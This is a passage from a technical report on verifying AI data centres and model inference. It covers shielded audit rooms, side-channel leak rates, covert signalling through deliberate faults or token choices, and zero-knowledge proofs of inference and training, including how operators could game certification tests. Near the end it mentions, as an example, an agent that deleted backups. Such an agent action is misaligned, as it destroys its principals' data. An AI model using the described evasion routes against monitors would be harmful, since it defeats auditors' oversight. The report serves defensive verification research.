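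Even with access to the program, an auditor may be unable to tell whether it trains a model, because an operator could disguise training code and no method can classify every possible program correctly. A list of approved models and serving software avoids this problem, because the auditor's cluster only has to check whether the hashes match.

### How much the room may leak

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the physical routes by which a computer can send hidden data, including radio waves, sound, power lines and cooling water. It cites an experiment in which ordinary memory chips transmitted 100,000 bits a second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall.

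The highest possible rate *C* of such a channel depends on its bandwidth *B* and on the strength of the signal *S* relative to the noise *N*:

*C* = *B* log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *S*/*N*)

A channel with a bandwidth of one gigahertz can carry no more than 1,000 bits a second if the signal is at most about seven ten-millionths as strong as the noise. Metal enclosures weaken the signal, and jammers add noise. The survey estimates that these defences could limit leaks to a few kilobits a second, using components that cost less than 1 percent as much as the monitored cluster. The estimate is rough, based on three weeks of research, and applies to an operator that tries to send data past the network taps.

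If the auditor's cluster leaked at 1 kilobit a second, a model of a trillion bytes would take

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits / 10<sup>3</sup> bits per second = 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds

or about 250 years, to leave the room. Compressing the weights sixteenfold first would reduce this to 16 years. A short description of a new training method, however, would be out in less than half a minute. Cankaya therefore sets a much stricter standard for the guarded room than for the rest of the data centre, and warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter there. The room may need only about three racks of equipment, which makes strict shielding more practical.

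Even with perfect shielding, a tampered cluster could pass on information by deliberately disagreeing with the others. Each such fault can carry more than the one bit that the working paper counts, because the cluster can also choose which replay to spoil. If the parties tolerate one fault a day among 3,200 replays, that choice conveys log<sub>2</sub>(3,201), or nearly 12 bits. The following table compares this with the physical leak:

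| Secret | Size | At 1 kilobit a second | At 12 bits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 250 years | 1.8 billion years |
| Source code of a serving system | 1 megabyte | 2.2 hours | 1,800 years |
| Description of a training method | 3 kilobytes | 24 seconds | 5.5 years |
| A user's question | 300 bytes | 2.4 seconds | 200 days |
| A cryptographic key | 32 bytes | a quarter of a second | 3 weeks |

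The parties could limit the second kind of leak to one bit a day by releasing a single combined verdict daily. They could also tolerate fewer faults, but then an accidental hardware error would be more likely to set off a dispute.

### From design to working system

Nobody has built the whole guarded room. Companies already sell the splitters and one-way links, and researchers have tested releasing a result only after a second computer has checked it. One group used 3,543 lines of hardware code to build a small device that recomputes a processor's arithmetic before letting its output through. Another prototype compared results across 30 processor cores, but they were identical and on a single chip, so a flaw in their design would have affected them all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* applies the same principle to the network taps by having processors that belong to different parties check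 each other's hashes.

Experts still have to work out how to install each party's computers in the room, how to power them without creating a way for data to leak, and whether to build a room in every data centre or send encrypted data to a few shared ones. With a room in every data centre, no data has to leave the site, but the operator has more places to guard.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets three targets, at least one of which must be met by any system meant to stop an operator from secretly training models on machines declared for ordinary use: account for more than 95 percent of all computation, wipe the machines' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs precisely enough to keep hidden communication below 0.01 percent of capacity. Its author knows of no demonstration that meets any of them. Cankaya estimates that wiping memory by filling it with random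 data takes tens of minutes for a group of servers' working memory and hours for their solid-state drives. The tolerance check by Rinberg and colleagues could let through about 50 times as much hidden data as the third target allows. Exact replay with a fixed seed could in principle meet that target, but Cankaya's published tests of the emulator don't yet cover decode.

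## Zero-knowledge proofs as a substitute for disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator convince an auditor that a computation is correct without revealing the secret inputs. The auditor never needs a machine that holds the weights, so *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats proofs as a possible replacement for its isolated facilities. In 2026 proofs became fast enough for random checks on large models. However, nearly all of them verify a copy of the model that uses whole numbers, and its computation differs slightly from the one the GPU ran.

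### From weights to equations

The operator proves a statement of the form

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

where *C* is a public computation such as a model's forward pass, *x* and *y* are the public input and output, and *w* stands for everything secret. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, list what the auditor and operator need from such a proof. An honest operator can always produce one. A dishonest operator can't produce one without secret values that really satisfy the equation. The auditor learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

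To prove one answer, the two sides proceed roughly as follows:

1. The operator converts the weights to whole numbers and commits to them, once per model. It uses a special commitment that lets it prove facts about the numbers later without showing them.
2. Both sides agree on the equations that describe a forward pass. Each matrix multiplication becomes a set of sums of products.
3. The operator runs the pass, records the intermediate numbers and commits to those as well.
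4. A hash of everything so far supplies random numbers, which the operator can't choose.
5. Working backwards from the output, the operator uses these numbers to reduce each claim about a layer's output to a claim about its input and weights.
6. The auditor checks every reduction and compares the remaining claims with the commitments.

Most recent systems use a method called sumcheck for the fifth step. Take the layer with weights 2 and 1 and input (3, 1), whose output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. The line *w*(*t*) = 2 − *t* passes through both weights, at *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, and *x*(*t*) = 3 − 2*t* does the same for the inputs. Their product is

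*g*(*t*) = 6 − 7*t* + 2*t*²

The operator sends *g*, and the auditor confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 6 + 1 = 7. If the random number is 5, the auditor computes *g*(5) = 21 and asks the operator to prove that *w*(5) × *x*(5) is also 21, which it is, because −3 × −7 = 21. An operator that claimed an output of 8 would have to send a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of *t*. *Sable* describes a system that draws *t* from about 2<sup>124</sup> possible values, so a false claim has practically no chance of passing. A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 such rounds, because each round halves the number of terms.

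A proof can also leak weights. In the example, an auditor who learns that *w*(5) = −3 has an equation for the two weights, and a second proof with another random number would reveal both. A zero-knowledge system hides such values behind random masks. Sable doesn't use masks, so a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

A language model needs exponentials and square roots as well as sums and products. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual way to handle exponentials and square roots in a proof. Both sides hold a public table of the function's inputs and outputs, and the operator proves that each pair it used is in the table.

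The weights and activations stay hidden, and the operator can also keep the prompt secret if it proves that the prompt matches a hash in the log. The architecture is usually public because it determines the equations that the proof checks. For image-recognition networks, researchers have hidden the architecture too, using proofs that reveal only the model's approximate size.

### Speed in 2024 and 2026

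In 2024 Sun and colleagues published zkLLM, a proof system designed for language models. It took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a forward pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Committing to the weights took another 986 seconds, according to *DiFR*.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving complete answers at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer Google model. Dividing the work among several machines raised the rate to as much as 1,855, and checking a proof took 1 to 3.7 seconds. These rates depend heavily on the hardware and the length of the text. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that DeepProve took 104 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small on 32 processor threads, or about 9 tokens a minute. Much of that time is fixed overhead, since proving 32 tokens took only 1.8 times as long as proving 4.

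Two systems from November 2026, Sable and FlashProve, handle much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens per text | Tokens proved per second | Weights stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama, 13 billion weights | One A100 | 2,048 | 2.6 | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights (16 billion active) | One H100 | 1,024 | 111 | Yes |
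| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 41 | No |

Proving is still much slower than running the model. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in the system's own serving software, and costs about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times the prefill time of an ordinary server.

Neither system offers an audit both secret weights and a full check of the reply. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token, the most likely next one. An optional mode checks a whole reply by a looser standard. Neither mode checks the random draws used to pick tokens, so the operator could still hide messages in its choice of tokens. Sable checks every token of the reply against a fixed seed, but it is safe only for models whose weights are already public.

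### A hundred GPUs in a fleet of 200,000

An auditor can sample proofs as it samples replays. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's speed, one GPU completes about 108 proofs a day, so 100 GPUs, or 0.05 percent of the fleet, complete about 11,000.

If *n* proofs all pass, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the non-compliant share of requests is below about 3/*n*, the same formula as for replays. For the unrounded figure of 10,760 proofs, that limit is 0.028 percent, even though the auditor has checked only one request in 1.6 million.

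The statistics are sound, but the 803 seconds apply to a short text and a small model. The average OpenRouter request has 6,000 tokens, about three times as many as zkLLM's test. Proving time also grows faster than the length of the text, because each token attends to all the earlier ones. Sable's proving time is 253 seconds for four texts of 4,096 tokens each and 398 seconds for a single text with the same total, 16,384 tokens.

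Cankaya assumes that each proof for a model 100 times larger takes only ten times as long, because zkLLM's proving time grew roughly with the square root of model size. This will probably not hold at that scale, since every proof has to cover all the weights in use. The next table shows how much these assumptions matter and applies the same calculation to the 2026 systems.

| Proof | Proofs a day on 100 GPUs | Non-compliant share that a clean day rules out |
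|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 13 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | 11,000 | Above 0.028% |
| The same with 6,000 tokens, if time grows in proportion | 3,700 | Above 0.082% |
| zkLLM, model 100 times larger, ten times the cost | 1,080 | Above 0.28% |
| zkLLM, model 100 times larger, 100 times the cost | 108 | Above 2.7% |
| Sable, 32 billion weights, 16,384 tokens | 21,700 | Above 0.014% |
| FlashProve, 16 billion active weights, 1,024 tokens | 940,000 | Above 0.0003% |

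Proofs have sped up by more than enough to offset the optimistic assumptions, at least for texts of moderate length. But 0.028 percent of 17 billion daily requests is still 4.8 million, so sampling proofs is no better than sampling replays at finding a single dangerous conversation.

The auditor should sample whole requests, because each token depends on everything before it. To prove token 10,000, the operator has to prove the computation for all 10,000. One proof can cover them all, because a single pass over the finished text gives the scores at every position. Gailly and colleagues likewise certify the finished sequence rather than each step of its generation. In floating-point arithmetic, this pass would round differently from the original decoding, but with whole numbers the results are the same. *DiFR* cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token text with zkLLM, which is unnecessarily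 pessimistic because it amounts to a separate 803-second proof for each token.

An operator can also prove only part of a run. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that divides a forward pass into chunks, commits to the values between them and proves a random selection. For a short text on TinyLlama, committing to 47 chunks and proving seven took 22 percent of the time needed to prove all 47. Five of the seven were drawn at random from a pool of 45, so the method would have an 11 percent chance of detecting a single false chunk in that pool.

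### Whole numbers and GPU rounding

Proof systems do their arithmetic in a finite field, where numbers wrap around at a fixed prime, as hours do on a clock. If the prime is 7, then 3 × 5 equals 1, because 15 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. A dishonest operator could use this wraparound to prove false results, so Sable limits every number to keep it below a prime of about 2 billion. Within those limits, addition is exact and gives the same result in any order.

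Floating-point arithmetic rounds after each operation, which is awkward to express in a finite field. zkLLM, FlashProve and Sable therefore generate proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, and *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) confirms that DeepProve does too.

The whole-number versions are close to the originals on average. In zkLLM, the perplexity of the 13-billion-weight model, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose only from 6.520 to 6.528. But the most likely token sometimes changes. It differed from the 16-bit model's at 13.7 percent of positions in Sable, and at 6.8 and 9.4 percent on two sets of text in FlashProve. Even at 6.8 percent, the two versions would agree on all 50 tokens of a short answer only about 3 percent of the time if the differences were independent.

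An operator can avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number model to its users, as Sable requires. This lowered the scores of two Qwen3 models by at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. If the operator serves the ordinary model instead, it will sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer. Song points out that these failures also leak information, because whether a proof exists depends on the hidden activations.

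A whole-number version of a model can't be used for exact replay, because its activations have different bits and so can't match a hash recorded during the original run. Cankaya suggests putting his emulator of GPU rounding inside a proof, but calls this an open and intricate problem. Sumcheck is efficient because it treats a sum of 4,096 products as a single claim. But an H100 rounds after every 16 products, so a faithful proof would have to cover 256 partial sums and the bits that the chip cuts off at each one. Nobody has measured how much slower such a proof would be.

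### Proofs that allow for floating-point arithmetic

In *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision*, Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that follows the standard for 64-bit floating-point numbers. For functions such as exponentials, it needed up to a thousand times fewer equations than earlier methods at full precision. They tested it on small tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits. GPUs run language models in 16 bits or fewer and add numbers in undocumented ways, so the system cannot yet prove what a GPU did.

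Song leaves the operator's ordinary serving software unchanged. The software records intermediate values while the model runs, and the operator later proves that randomly chosen blocks of the computation are correct to within rounding error. Each block starts from the recorded inputs, so errors don't build up from one block to the next. In tests on five models, none of the 1.85 million honestly computed blocks from matrix multiplications and expert layers failed the check. The proof also keeps secret the number of layers, the hidden instructions and any hidden reasoning.

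The number of blocks to check depends on σ, the smallest false share of the computation that the auditor wants to catch. An operator could secretly retry until the selection missed the false blocks, so Song allows for 2<sup>64</sup> attempts. With σ at its default of one half, 105 samples make the chance of a miss 2<sup>−105</sup> per attempt, or at most 2<sup>−41</sup> across all the attempts. The guarantee does not cover an operator who skips just under half of the computation, or replaces just under half of the tokens, in every response. Lowering σ to 10 percent makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

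Song designed the system to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, and says it doesn't protect against small changes to the output. An auditor worried about messages hidden in such changes would need something stricter. The largest model for which Song reports the time of a full proof of this kind has 0.6 billion weights, and the proof took 450 seconds of GPU time.

### Missing equations

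A proof is only as good as its equations. Suppose a model has to divide 17 by 5 and drop the remainder. The equation is

17 = 5*q* + *r*

and the correct answer is *q* = 3 with *r* = 2. If the programmer forgets to require that *r* is less than 5, then *q* = 1 with *r* = 12 also satisfies the equation, and the operator can prove a false result. Whole-number models contain such rounding steps in every layer.

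Ordinary testing easily misses this kind of error because every honest proof still passes. A mistake in a replay program is more likely to be noticed, since honest runs would fail to match. Riasi and colleagues had to add constraints to existing methods for tables and number ranges to stop malicious provers from exploiting them.

Tomer Solberg proved that each building block of Sable's equations has exactly one valid output. FlashProve uses Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to verify the security of its protocol, but only tests the programs that carry it out, so a programming mistake could still let a false statement through. An auditor would want to inspect the equations and the checking program, both of which the operator can publish without revealing the weights.

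### Proofs of training

Training is harder to prove than a single answer because each step adds a backward pass and an update to the weights. VeriLoRA, which proves fine-tuning with LoRA, took about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove one step on a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove, even though LoRA trains only a small part of the model.

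Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose to prove only selected steps, using the GPU's actual arithmetic:

1. Before training, the operator commits to the data, the initial weights and the architecture.
2. At every step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate numbers in each layer, and network taps hash the traffic between machines.
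3. The auditor picks a step, and the operator runs it again on its own GPUs.
4. A program that can prove its own correct execution checks the results against the hashes. It then recomputes randomly chosen entries in BF16.

The method's third step relies on exact replay, because any difference in rounding would change the hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the method would add 2 to 10 percent to the operator's costs for a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, mostly for deterministic kernels. That estimate excludes generating the proofs. They cite an earlier estimate that put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. Nobody has built the system, and they expect a deployable prototype to take about 36 months. They list 13 open problems, and the design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. Checking random entries would expose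 widespread errors but could miss a change to a few numbers.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove how well a finished model performs, without proving how it was trained. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text or how often it refuses harmful requests. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the operator has committed to the weights. The operator then runs the model on these texts and proves its score. For a model with 13 billion weights and texts of 512 tokens, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. The score can't show which data the operator trained the model on or whether the operator followed an agreed procedure.

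### A certified model that fails in use

The order of events in that protocol matters because an operator who knows the test can prepare for it. Luck and colleagues created training data that made a model over 99 percent accurate on an auditor's test set, a result that a valid proof could certify, but less than 30 percent accurate on new examples of the same kind. The weights stayed the same, so a commitment to them offered no protection.

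A study of nine published schemes for certifying models found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six were vulnerable if the auditor used public test data, as the schemes' descriptions suggest auditors would. The remedy is to use fresh test data that is independent of the model and its training. An auditor can't safely reuse a test set once the operator has seen much of it.

Proofs about past runs largely avoid this problem, since the conversation has already happened. The problem returns when the auditor wants to interpret the activations, because the operator generates the proof and would need the auditor's probe to do so, even if the auditor wanted to keep the probe secret.

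### Fixed questions and open exploration

A zero-knowledge proof works only for a question that both sides can write as equations beforehand. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that audits by definition compare a system with a predefined baseline, and they consider full zero-knowledge proofs most suitable for audits on demand. An auditor could use a proof to check whether the approved model wrote a particular answer, but not to find out why an agent deleted the backups, because no one can write the equations for that question until they have some idea of the reason.

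An investigator working on the second question might start with the logit lens, then try a probe, then change an activation. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, and most leads produce nothing useful. With proofs, the operator would have to agree to each new question, adapt the equations to it and run the prover again.

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the answer, but the answer can itself disclose private information. An auditor who asks for a whole activation vector receives it, along with everything it reveals about the weights and the user's text. Many short answers can also reveal private text when combined. Identifying a token takes about 17 bits, so about 17 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any token in a private conversation, and at most about 1,700 are enough for a 100-token message.

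The parties could limit the number of questions or approve a list of them in advance. Either rule would protect the operator's secrets and its users, but would also limit what an investigator could discover. Proofs may be more useful after investigators have finished exploring. If a few trusted investigators examined the activations inside an isolated facility and traced the deletion to a particular internal signal, the operator could prove that finding to others without showing them the weights.
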